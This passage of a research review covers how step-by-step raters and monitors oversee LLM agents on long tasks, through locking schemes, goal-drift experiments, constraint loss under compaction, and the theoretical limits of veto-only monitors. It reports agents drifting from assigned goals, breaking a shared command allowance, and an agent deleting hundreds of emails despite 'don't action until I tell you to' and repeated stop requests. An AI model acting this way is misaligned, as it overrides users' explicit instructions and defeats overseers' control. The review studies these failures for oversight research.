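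| Method | While the manager decides | Approvals that became invalid | Unrelated transfers finished during the wait, with 64 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock everything | All other transfers wait | 0% | 0% |
| Recheck afterwards | Others may spend the money | 100% | 18.0% |
| Hold the budget | Others wait if they need the same budget | 0% | 7.5% |
| Reserve the amount | Others can use only what remains | 0% | 12.4% |

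Rechecking prevents overspending, but the program may then refuse a transfer the manager has already approved. Reserving the amount works better for anything that can run out, such as money or stock. With eight teams or fewer, all three MasuGate methods let every unrelated transfer finish, so the low figures at 64 teams are partly due to a slow prototype.

In another test, 256 transfers competed for a budget that had room for only 50. Two systems that checked the rule without locking the budget let through about 80 on average, while MasuGate let through exactly 50. MasuGate was slightly slower than using one lock for everything when transfers were instantaneous, but about 1.6 times as fast when each took 10 milliseconds.

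A purchasing simulation compared MasuGate with two existing tools for controlling agents. On average, out of 256 purchases, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit completed 71.6, of which 59.0 were valid; Omnigent completed 107.6, of which 66.2 were valid; and MasuGate completed 70.6, all of them valid. The simulated agents were scripted programs, not language models, so the tests show that the locking works but not how often approvals go stale in practice. MasuGate also can't protect an approval from direct database edits or undeclared dependencies.

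Enforcing a shared limit works better than showing agents the current total. In another of Heng's tests, a team of three agents shared an allowance of 20 commands and exceeded it in all five runs. When the agents could see the current count, they still exceeded the allowance in four of five runs. They stayed within it every time when software refused the 21st command.

### How well do models keep track of a changing state?

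Even when nobody else changes the world state, an agent has to carry values correctly from one step to the next. Pai and Xian (*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, 2026) tested this by having a model compute MD5, a procedure that turns a text into a 32-character code. Tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to pass four numbers from call to call and reorder them after each of 64 rounds. The procedure takes 196 calls, and a single mistake almost certainly gives the wrong code.

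The model, gpt-oss-120b, produced a code in 34 runs, and 21 of those codes were correct (62%). If every call were equally likely to go wrong, this would mean an accuracy of about 99.75% per call. Another 71 runs produced no code, some because the researchers had stopped them during development. Counting all 71 as failures lowers the success rate to 20% and the accuracy per call to about 99.2%. The same model on another provider's servers finished only two runs, both with the wrong code.

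The most common new error was putting the four numbers in the wrong order. Every later tool result was correct for the numbers the model had supplied, so a rater who checked only the arithmetic would have approved the rest of the run. Comparing each call with the one before it could have revealed the first mistake.

The model also failed early if the software removed its previous reasoning from the record. This seems to conflict with Sinha and colleagues' suggestion that deleting earlier reasoning may help models avoid repeating mistakes. The difference may be due to the tasks, since the running total in Sinha's task contained everything the model needed for the next turn, while in the MD5 task the model also had to remember its place in the procedure.

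Pai and Xian tested only one length. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on a 400-step bookkeeping task. At each step, the model had to number the record, add two figures and say whether the record's code had appeared before. The model never miscounted in 8,000 steps. Errors in judging whether a code was a repeat rose from 0.19% of steps in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because some repeats were further back and partly because the model increasingly mistook new codes for old ones.

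But the count was easy to disrupt. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the model miscounted in all 20 runs. In a separate test, Serval changed one of the model's earlier counts by 10, and the model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. Each new number was one higher than the last, so a rater who compared neighbouring lines would have seen nothing wrong. Restating the correct count before every record fixed the error within two steps. In the irrelevant-text test, the effect of a single reminder often didn't last. The model had extended reasoning turned off. The correct count came from the test software, which an ordinary agent wouldn't have.

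*Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) measured accuracy by the number of times a fact had changed.

| Model and memory | No change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, retrieving 20 stored notes | 86% | 71% | 43% | 29% | 14% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, retrieving 20 stored notes | 71% | 71% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, memory agent with a hint | 71% | 86% | 71% | 86% | 86% | 71% |
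| Gemini 3 Flash, Mem0 memory agent with a hint | 71% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Judging by the percentages, each cell probably has only seven questions, so small differences mean nothing. But with retrieval, a model has to work out the current state from many old notes, and it clearly does worse with each change. The best memory agents show no such decline.

Recent models still fail more often on longer tasks. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) tested six models on command-line tasks made up of successive segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 88% of the segments it reached and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%, so only 47% and 16% of their runs completed all six segments. The failures had many possible causes, so these figures don't measure state tracking alone.

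### Comparing the final state with the intended one

A test can check the database after the run instead of relying on the agent's account of what it did. The designers specify what the database should contain at the end and compare that with what it actually contains. τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, grades agents this way, and *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) does the same for 507 business tasks, such as returning goods or changing an insurance policy. An agent can take any route to the right result, but a refund on the wrong order counts as a failure however convincing the agent's final message is. In the case of the automatic email replies, the comparison also had to check the type of the stored value, because the agent had saved text where the software needed a yes or no.

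*One Success Isn't Reliability* checks the agent's final message as well as the final database in 30 of its tasks, because the database doesn't show what the agent told the user. In Kraishan's results, 60.4% of runs ended in the same state as an undisturbed run after a tool returned a plausible wrong value, compared with 63.3% of runs without a fault. The wrong values barely affected the database, but they could still end up in the agent's answers.

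The comparison also doesn't identify the step that went wrong. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) makes this point about its own pass-or-fail score. Agents in its test environment can't undo their changes. A step based on a stale value can also escape notice if the result happens to be right. Outside a test, people usually don't have a complete description of the intended database to compare with. The bicycle shop's owner could have counted the customers in the new database, but a full list of correct records would have made most of the agent's work unnecessary.

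## How is part of the goal lost midway?

An agent can have an accurate picture of the world and still fail because it stops pursuing part of what the user asked for. Suppose a music school asks an agent to organise its summer concert. The agent has to hire a hall, invite the parents, order printed programmes and order a wheelchair ramp for one of the performers. It must not pass on the parents' addresses.

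Part of the goal may be lost through omission, when the agent never acts on a requirement such as ordering the ramp. The agent may also stop obeying a constraint. For example, it may keep the addresses private for two weeks, then send them to the printer, who has offered to post the programmes. Or a subgoal, a job that matters only because it helps with the main task, may replace the goal. The agent might decide to include short biographies of the performers, then keep collecting and polishing them until it misses the printer's deadline.

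### Why an omission leaves no wrong step

Suppose the concert run has 30 steps and none of them concerns the ramp. If the school had never asked for a ramp, the same 30 steps would make a perfect run. Each step is needed either way, so a rater who reviews them one by one is right to approve them all. The run fails because a 31st step is missing, and the rater is never asked to approve a step the agent doesn't propose.

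A rater could still object that the agent should be doing something else, but the order of the jobs is mostly up to the agent. It can put off hiring the ramp from Monday to Tuesday, and then to Wednesday. Delaying it becomes a mistake only when time runs out. If the hire firm takes orders until noon on Thursday and the agent starts a long proofread at 11:30 that morning, it has chosen the wrong job, even though it proofreads correctly. To notice this, the rater needs the original request, the record of the run so far and the firm's deadline.

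An omission is easiest to catch in the final message. If the agent reports that everything is ready, a rater with the school's list can check each item, but by then it may be too late to get a ramp.

Omissions are also hard to find in labelled records. TRAVERSE counts a decision as a mistake only if it changes something, so some of its failed runs with no marked mistake may have failed because of an omission.

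### Goal drift in a simulated investment fund

In their *Technical Report* on goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had language models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the record, gave each agent a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Each time step was one trading quarter, in which the agent received new prices and used tools to buy and sell stocks. Some stocks suited the goal and the others suited a competing goal, such as profit, so money spent on one goal couldn't be spent on the other.

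The researchers used two methods to try to make the agents drift. In one, the agent spent 30 quarters reading news about more successful rivals and emails from unhappy stakeholders. These messages encouraged the competing goal but never included a direct instruction for the agent to change its own.

In the other setup, called goal switching, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profit as a means to its real goal, then return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. The agent had to check the size itself. In one illustration, the fund passes $5 billion in the ninth quarter, so buying a profitable high-emission stock is right in the eighth quarter but wrong in the ninth. A rater who sees only the purchase can't tell whether it was right.

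Arike and colleagues scored drift by comparing each run with a baseline run by the same model, which had neither pressure nor a temporary goal. They used two scores, which both run from 0 to 1 and count negative differences as 0:

- Drift through action is the share of the available money that went into stocks suited to the goal in the baseline run, minus the same share in the tested run. If the agent invested 80% of its money that way in the baseline and 60% under test, the score is 0.2.
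- Drift through inaction applies only to goal switching. It is the share of the final portfolio still in stocks from the temporary goal, minus the same share in the baseline. If the agent ends with 30% in such stocks and the baseline run ended with 5%, the score is 0.25.

The system prompt explicitly told the agent to sell its high-emission stocks when it returned to the main goal, so the inaction score measures the agent's failure to follow that instruction.

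All four models drifted to some degree. Under pressure, with a prompt that only stated the goal, drift through action ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding a reminder that this was the agent's only goal greatly reduced the drift, but didn't prevent it in the goal-switching runs, where drift grew with the length of the temporary phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters.

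Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. In 240 goal-switching runs, it never scored above 0 for drift through action, and it drifted only slightly through inaction after a temporary phase of 64 quarters. That phase took up over 90,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words a model reads). Arike and colleagues report that the best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal over 100,000 tokens, a total that presumably includes the ten quarters after that phase.

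Agents usually drifted more through inaction than through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed this most clearly. After the switch, it put almost all its new money into the right stocks, but the longer the temporary phase had been, the more it failed to sell the old ones. A rater who checked only its purchases would have had no reason to object in any quarter.

Arike and colleagues also asked each agent at the end of the run what its goal was. When pressure followed the temporary phase, GPT-4o mini named something other than its assigned goal in a large majority of runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. The subgoal seems to have replaced GPT-4o mini's goal, or at least mixed with it.

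This early study tested models that now have much stronger successors. Its setting is also artificial, since real agents rarely have to choose between two opposite goals while receiving a stream of messages in favor of the wrong one. Arike and colleagues advise against using the test to compare future models because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Newer models can inherit drift

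In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave newer models the same fund to run. They scored each quarter separately, so an agent's score could return to 0 after a lapse. When the goal was profit, the newer models showed practically no drift over 30 quarters of pressure to care about emissions.

To test what happens when a model takes over from a weaker one, the researchers then gave each model the record of a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had it manage the fund for ten more quarters. In a separate test, each model pursued profit itself for 15 quarters before the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions.

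| Model | After taking over GPT-4o mini's run | After the researchers reversed its own goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Kept to the goal | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Usually identified the goal but pursued it poorly | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Usually identified the goal but pursued it poorly | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Took over the drift | Switched |
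| Qwen3-235B | Took over the drift | Carried on with the old goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Took over some of the drift | Carried on with the old goal |

When a model took over after a 32-quarter temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but, like Claude 3.5 Haiku, didn't sell the old ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt required the agent to use its whole budget, including the money tied up in stocks it already held. Some models need that requirement stated explicitly. GPT-5-mini met the goal only when the prompt included it. Some of what looks like drift may therefore be a reasonable reading of a vague instruction.

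The takeover test under pressure used a single run by GPT-4o mini, so it's hard to know how far the result generalises. The effect was also weaker in a second setting, where the agent ordered the queue in an emergency room. Its goal was to put insured patients first, but it was pressured to put the sickest first. Drifting would have been better for the patients, which may also have affected the models. Only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift after taking over under pressure. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is simpler than running a portfolio and leaves less room for error.

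Steps are hard to rate after a new agent takes over a task. The new agent's purchases match those of the previous 30 quarters, so a rater who judges each step by whether it fits the recent record will approve them. The rater has to check the purchases against the system prompt.

### Why do agents drift?

The length of the record after the original request explains little of the drift on its own. Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a message of the same length that only repeated one token. The agents then drifted much less than after a real temporary phase, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell.

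*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) gives some support to this. Agents debugged a simulated web application for 5 to 25 turns while following eight formatting rules they had read at the second turn. They broke the rules more often in runs that also included descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all. For two models, Gamage also tried neutral descriptions of similar length. The content of the cloud descriptions, not their length, accounted for 62% of the added violations in one model and all of them in the other, so the content of the record seems to matter more than its length.

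Agents may also imitate their own recent behaviour. To test this, Arike and colleagues kept the user's messages from the temporary phase but replaced everything the agent had written with a meaningless sentence. The longer this phase was, the more the agents drifted afterwards. Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original drift scores weren't statistically significant. The test also can't distinguish a changed goal from a breakdown, since an agent that copies nonsense makes no trades and so gets a high drift score.

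The takeover results are better evidence for imitation, because the record there contained sensible trades for the wrong goal. The effect resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found with running totals, where wrong answers in the record led to more wrong answers. Thinking models did not show this effect in that toy task. In the trading fund they were more resistant than models without thinking, but only the two GPT-5 models reliably kept to the goal after a takeover under pressure.

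An agent can also receive competing instructions during a task. Arike and colleagues found that such messages worked best when they appealed to the agent's helpfulness, for example by pointing out what a change of strategy would do for a pension fund, and that blunt demands worked less well. Menon and colleagues had the user ask for low emissions right after a system prompt that asked for profit. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking mostly followed the user. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt most often after the GPT-5 models, yet it was one of the models most prone to inheriting drift. Ranking instructions correctly therefore doesn't seem to be enough to prevent drift.

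In a real task, following the user's newer request might be right, because people change their minds. To judge such a step, a rater needs to know who is allowed to change the goal.

### Are bans easier to forget than requirements?

Gamage's eight rules included three things that every reply had to contain, such as an incident number, and five things that no reply could contain, such as bullet points. Gamage calls the bans "omission constraints" because an agent obeys them by leaving something out. (An omission in the usual sense, where the agent never does a job it was asked to do, is nearly the reverse.)

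Mistral Large 3's compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, but the model included the required incident number every time. A rater who took the incident number as a sign that the agent was still following its instructions would have been wrong more and more often. Gamage found a significant difference between bans and requirements in three of the four models with detailed data, while Gemma 4 31B followed both almost perfectly.

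The difference is probably because each earlier reply contains the incident number, so the agent can follow the rule by continuing its own pattern, while obeying a ban leaves nothing to copy. If this is right, the result doesn't carry over to requirements that an agent has to meet only once, such as ordering a ramp or selling old stocks, and these are the ones that get dropped with no visible sign. Gamage tested only formatting rules, so bans on harmful actions may hold up better or worse.

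### The deleted inbox

*Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes constraints that weaken in a long record from constraints that compaction deletes, as it did in the bicycle shop.

In February 2026, compaction seems to have deleted an instruction that Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had given to an agent. The agent, OpenClaw, runs on a person's own computer and can manage their email. According to Tom's Hardware, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete from an inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting emails anyway, over 200 in total according to Dataconomy. She told it twice to stop, then ran to the computer and shut it down. International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces her 23 February post about the incident.

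Ahmed (2026) recounts in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Yue first tried the agent on a small test inbox, where it behaved, and called her decision to move on to the real one a "rookie mistake". The usual explanation is that the much larger inbox filled the record and compaction removed her instruction. That is plausible, but the reports appear to rely on Yue's account rather than a log of the run.

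Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the failure in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete from an inbox, but not to act until told. Once the record passed 100,000 tokens, software compacted it, and the agent then received a scripted message such as "continue". Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without permission afterward.

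The instruction survived in the summaries of only 25 of the 100 sessions. Two of those 25 ended in deletions (8%), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%). Repeating the instruction right after compaction cut the sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have remained because compaction could also change the task. In one session's summary, the request to suggest deletions had become a task of deleting promotional and spam emails. A rater who saw only that summary would have approved the deletions. The sessions used 20 random starting points with five ways of saying "continue" for each, so they probably varied less than 100 independent sessions would have.

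### What do summaries leave out?

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, measured how constraints disappear over several summaries. They worked 20 constraints into a simulated 88-turn conversation about a software project, mentioning each one once in passing. Every constraint departed from the usual choice, such as retrying a failed request seven times instead of three. A model summarised the conversation, the work continued, and the model summarised the result.

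The share of constraints still intact was 91% after one summary, 62% after two, and 46% after three. Where a constraint had disappeared, the model went back to the usual choice without any sign of doubt. A rater would see three retries, which is a very common setting.

Zahn and Chana have a stake in this result, because their paper proposes a rival method that stores each fact as a separate database entry, and that method lost nothing in their tests. Their summaries were also very short. The original conversation had about 23,000 characters, and the third summary represented a total compression of 31 to 1. If that is relative to the original conversation, the summary had about 740 characters, or 37 for each of the 20 constraints, and could hardly have held them all. They repeated a compaction test on four models, but apparently only with facts, not constraints.

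Independent studies have since found the same kind of loss. Wang, Zhang and colleagues inserted a constraint at the start of records of about 100,000 tokens and had several programs and models compact them. On average, 17% of the constraints survived. Among constraints that occurred naturally in coding tasks, no method kept more than 28.6%. In one set of records, around 90% survived when the record was only 10,000 tokens long. The summaries were about as long as those of the longer records, so the loss depends heavily on how much else a summary has to cover.

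These figures may be too pessimistic for the best agents. Most of the models were small and open, and GPT-5.4 mini kept between 6.7% and 98% of constraints, depending on the material. Constraints were lost most often in chat records that the researchers had assembled from over a hundred conversations each, which hardly resemble a single task.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on longer and more realistic work. In one test, agents had to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Three rules barred them from copying the original program, building on it or using the internet. Although the prompt for the summaries explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth omitted about two.

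Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5 rules on average, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex. This difference may explain part of the rise over time, since the GPT models compacted often and probably wrote most of the late summaries. Task scores barely depended on how often Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 compacted their records, so the lost rules had no visible effect on the results.

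A rule missing from a summary also doesn't prove that the agent broke it. When agents cheated in these runs, they started before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that breaking a rule may instead cause its omission from the summary, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to restate it.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them (about 75% with a different model as judge), far more than the average of 17% that Wang, Zhang and colleagues found. Summaries left out 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues think that models write down what they need to continue, and that an agent can often recover what it is building from its own files.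 But a request not to touch a certain folder may exist only in the conversation, so compaction is more likely to make an agent break a rule like this than forget a feature.

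## Which failures can no step rater see?

A step rater can miss a failure because it was careless or because it couldn't see the fact that decided the outcome. Two runs can look the same to a rater up to and including some step, even though that step does no harm in one run, where the task succeeds, and ruins the task in the other. Even a careful rater will give the step the same verdict in both runs, so it will be wrong in one of them.

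Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder of old photos to free disk space in two runs with identical records, neither of which mentions a backup. The photos are backed up on another computer in only one of the runs. A rater who sees only the record can approve both deletions, which loses the photos in one run, or reject both, which blocks a harmless clean-up in the other. More skill doesn't help, because the rater sees the same thing both times. Guessing doesn't help either. A rater who approves 70% of such requests at random loses the photos in 70% of the cases without a backup and blocks 30% of the harmless deletions. These two error rates add up to 100% whatever share of requests the rater approves.

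The rater can still choose between wrongly approving some requests and wrongly rejecting others. Suppose the backup is missing in one case out of fifty, and each needless rejection costs €5 in somebody's time. Rejecting all fifty requests wastes €245 and saves one set of photos. If the photos are worth less than that, the rater should approve all fifty, and one run will fail even though approval was the right policy.

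Bad and sound runs rarely look exactly alike, but the more similar they look, the less accurately a rater can tell them apart. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad runs a rater blocks and the share of sound runs it approves. No rater that reads a single run can exceed ½ + ½·TV, where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different bad and sound runs look to the rater. TV is 0 if they look the same and 1 if nothing the rater sees in a bad run ever occurs in a sound one. Suppose opening hours are missing from the websites of 20% of good venues and 50% of bad ones, and the rater can see no other difference. TV is then 0.3, so the best possible balanced accuracy is 65%. A rater reaches this by rejecting every venue without opening hours, which blocks 50% of the bad ones and approves 80% of the good ones.

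The inequality is a classical result, and Xu measures how far real raters fall below the bound it sets. Nine language models checked whether a service had leaked one customer's data to another. When the leaked value was obviously the wrong kind of data, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address, a 20-line program got every case right, while the models averaged 60.9%. Telling the models what to check raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. The models were no newer than Claude Sonnet 4, so current ones may do better, but raters evidently miss a good deal that is visible to them, and the indistinguishability argument covers only failures that they cannot see.

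### Four raters

How much a rater can tell depends on what the rater sees. Four imaginary raters cover the range:

- The step-only rater sees one step: the agent's reasoning, its action and the response.
- The record reader also has the original request and every earlier step of the run.
- The inspector can also look at the world state, for instance by opening a file or querying a database.
- The forecaster also knows the value of every state, meaning the chance that the task still succeeds from there.

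A pair of runs defeats a rater if the runs look the same to that rater but the step deserves approval in only one. Each rater in the list sees everything the raters above it see, so a pair that defeats the inspector also defeats the record reader and the step-only rater.

Each rater uses one of the three readings of "reasonable". The step-only rater judges a step alone, the record reader judges it with the run so far, and the inspector judges it by what anyone could have found out. The people who labelled TRAVERSE were record readers, so the 43% of failed runs in which they marked no mistake can include any kind of failure that a record reader can't tell from a success.

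### One concert in several versions

The music school's summer concert provides pairs for most of the failures described so far. The agent must hire a hall, invite the parents, and order programmes and a wheelchair ramp, without passing on the parents' addresses. Suppose the school has also set a €500 limit for refreshments.

A step-only rater can't see when small purchases add up to an overspend. The agent orders juice for €60 in two runs, having already spent €400 on refreshments in one and €460 in the other. The order looks the same in both runs but breaks the limit only in the second. The record reader catches this by adding up the orders. If the shop charges for delivery and the charges appear only on the school's bank statement, the record reader gets the total wrong, and only a rater who can open the statement gets it right.

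A record reader can't tell when a fact the agent relies on is out of date. On Monday the agent reads on the hall's website that there is a piano on the stage, and on Wednesday it tells the pianist not to bring a keyboard. In one run the piano is still there, and in the other the hall sent it away for repair on Tuesday. The two records are identical, so the record reader approves the message both times. The inspector calls the hall on Wednesday and catches the problem, but would miss it if the hall sent the piano away an hour after the call. The inspector's approval is reliable only if nobody can change the state between the check and the action.

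The choice of the hall can defeat every rater, depending on what goes wrong:

- The agent books a hall with 120 seats. The step-only rater doesn't know whether the school expects 100 guests or 200.
- In one run the hall's calendar, which the agent never opened, shows building work on the day of the concert. The record reader can't tell this run from one with an empty calendar, but the inspector can.
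- In one run a lorry crashes into the hall a month after the booking. On the day of the booking, the inspector would have found the same hall in both runs.

The forecaster can't foresee the lorry either, so it would give both runs the same small chance of a sudden closure. If no other hall was safer, approving the booking was correct in both runs, and one concert failed through bad luck. The library that later signed an exclusive catering contract is a similar case.

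A rater could identify some early mistakes from the information available at the time. In noughts and crosses, a bad reply to the opening move can lose the game, although both players see the whole board. The indistinguishability argument doesn't apply here, because good and bad replies produce visibly different boards. A rater who approves a bad reply has all the information needed to reject it, but lacks the time or skill to work out where it leads.

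A forbidden action can also look like an allowed one. If the agent sends the parents' addresses to the printer, a rater that sees only that step can't tell whether the school has forbidden this, but a rater that reads the record can, if the record still contains the school's original instructions.

### Rules that depend on earlier steps

A step-only rater sometimes fails because the rule depends on earlier steps. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a report. It reads from a customer database, looks up financial data, fetches competitors' prices from the web and emails the report to someone outside the company. Whether the email breaks company policy depends on what the agent read beforehand.

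No rule about the email alone can capture that policy. Suppose the agent emails the same one-sentence report, "Demand will probably fall in the spring," in two runs. In the first run it concluded this from published statistics, and in the second from confidential accounts. A rule based only on the email has to treat the two runs alike, but the company's policy allows the first and forbids the second. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) makes the same general point about controls that check one event at a time.

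Kaptein and colleagues write each rule as a function of the agent's identity, its path (the steps so far), the action it proposes, and a shared log of what all agents have done. Ordinary access control, which gives each agent a list of permitted tools, uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. Five of the paper's eight example rules need the path.

They also conclude that no access restriction can enforce a rule that depends on earlier steps. That is a little too strong, because the company could forbid the agent to send any email to outsiders. This would stop confidential figures from leaving by email, but it would also block harmless reports. A rule about single steps can enforce the company's policy only by also forbidding actions the policy allows.

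A rater can apply the policy exactly without rereading the whole run. For the email, the rater needs only one extra fact, whether the agent has read confidential data. Kaptein and colleagues propose a short list of such facts, which software updates after each step, and argue that it contains everything their example rules need from the past. A step-only rater who sees this list with each step can therefore do as well on those rules as a rater who reads the whole record. But someone has to choose the facts in advance, and the list won't include the fact needed for a rule nobody thought of. The paper contains no experiments, and Kaptein and Khan work at Kyvvu, a company developing such a system.

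In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran an agent 60 times. In 22 of those runs, it went beyond its user's consent through a combination of individually permitted steps. A guard that checked each action against the user's intent made no measurable difference, but one that accounted for how the actions combined stopped all the violations.

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give another reason why a rule may need to take earlier steps into account. Suppose a user tells an agent to refund the person who sent money last week. Nobody knows the right recipient and amount until the agent has read the list of payments, so a list of permitted tools has to allow payments of any size to anyone. Their system, built at Google, makes the agent read the payments first and then lets it pay only a sender and an amount from that list. They calculated that, if an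 attacker had complete control of the agent, such rules would block between 62% and 85% of attacks in a set of long tasks, about twice as many as lists of permitted tools.

A rule can also involve the paths of several agents. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank that must keep its advisers and traders apart. The advisers' agent reads about a pending deal and then asks the traders' agent for help. The answer may contain information that nobody should hold alongside the details of the deal. Neither agent breaks a rule by itself, so a record reader who has only one agent's run can't see the violation, but the inspector can see it in the shared log.

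*Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from 5G networks, which can reserve part of their capacity, known as a slice, for a particular use such as the emergency services. A scheduling agent lowers the priority of the public-safety slice little by little. Every reallocation passes its local check, but the slice ends up missing its prescribed recovery window.

They give the case in one sentence, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose the slice must be able to return to full capacity within ten seconds, and each reallocation adds two seconds to its recovery time. To a rater who sees only the reallocation, an increase from four seconds to six looks the same as one from ten to twelve. A rater who reads the record can count the reallocations and reject the sixth. But if that rater notices only after the sixth has gone through, rejecting further steps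 doesn't restore the capacity, and the slice still misses the ten-second limit.

### What can a rater achieve by saying no?

Computer scientists had studied this question long before language-model agents existed. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, distinguish two kinds of requirement.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. If a run violates one, it does so at a definite point, and nothing after that point can undo the violation. The ban on sharing the parents' addresses is a safety property because the agent can't take them back once the printer has them.

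A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. By Alpern and Schneider's definition, any unfinished run can still be continued in a way that satisfies the property. For example, "the agent orders a ramp at some point" is a liveness property if there is no deadline.

In symbols, let P be the set of runs that satisfy a requirement, let σ be a run, and let σᵢ be its first i states. P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P, there is an i such that σᵢ followed by any continuation is also outside P. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some continuation β for which αβ is in P. (The definitions use infinite runs, so a run that has ended counts as repeating its last state forever.)

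Alpern and Schneider prove that every requirement combines a safety property and a liveness property. For the requirement that a task succeeds, the safety property is that success never becomes impossible, and the liveness property is that the run eventually succeeds if success stays possible. A run can therefore fail because some event makes success impossible, or because the agent never succeeds even though success stays possible throughout.

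*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that if a monitor watches a run step by step and can only stop it, the monitor can enforce at most safety properties. The monitor judges each run on its own. It can't let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will repair it, because it doesn't know the future. It must also reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Together, these three conditions define a safety property. The monitor's decisions can still depend on earlier steps. To enforce the rule that a program may send no messages after it has read a file, the monitor only has to remember whether the program has read one.

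Schneider gives the example of a customer who has paid for a service. After the payment, a monitor can block everything the seller does except providing the service, but it can't guarantee that the customer gets it, because the seller can stop acting.

A rater can treat the ramp in the same way. If the hire firm takes orders until noon on Thursday, the rater can reject every step from 11:30 onward except the ramp order. Then either the agent orders the ramp, or the run halts and the performer has no ramp.

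Before that, the rater has no reason to reject any step because of the ramp. Two runs can share the same first thirty steps, all of them useful, even if the agent orders the ramp next in one and never orders it in the other. At step 30, neither the record reader nor the inspector can see a difference between them. An agent in the simulated investment fund was in the same position every quarter that it bought the right stocks and put off selling the old ones.

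An omission becomes a wrong step if the agent needs approval to finish. Alpern and Schneider count "the program never ends in a wrong state" as a safety property, because a wrong ending happens at an identifiable point. If "I am finished" is reviewed like any other step, the record reader can compare the school's list with the record, find no order for a ramp and reject the message. The inspector can also catch an agent that claims to have ordered a ramp when the hire firm has no such order. But approval prompts usually cover actions such as commands and file edits, and an agent's run ends with an ordinary message. A system that requires approval only for tool use therefore leaves out the final message, which is the step where an omission shows.

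The agent might also never claim to be finished. Eventually finishing is itself a liveness property, meaning that no particular step can violate it, so the rater also needs a limit on the length of the run.

A deadline turns the omission into a violation at a definite moment, here noon on Thursday, so the requirement becomes a safety property. A monitor still can't enforce it, because stopping the agent doesn't stop the clock. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) makes this precise by separating the events a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce the rule that nobody may log in for three minutes after a failed attempt, because it can block the login, but it can't enforce the rule that a delivery must follow each request within three minutes, because it can't stop time from passing.

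Schneider points out that a monitor can enforce a limit on the number of steps. If the agent may take at most twenty steps without ordering the ramp, the monitor can stop it before the twenty-first, which keeps the agent within the rule but leaves the school without a ramp.

A rater that can do more than veto steps can do better. Basin and colleagues mention work by Ligatti and others on monitors that can insert their own actions. Such a monitor could order the ramp itself, but it would have to know how to do that part of the agent's job. Recent systems for controlling agents mostly address only safety. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that their system raises no alarm when an attacker persuades the agent to stop working, and *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) leaves liveness to a later paper.

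### Rules about many runs

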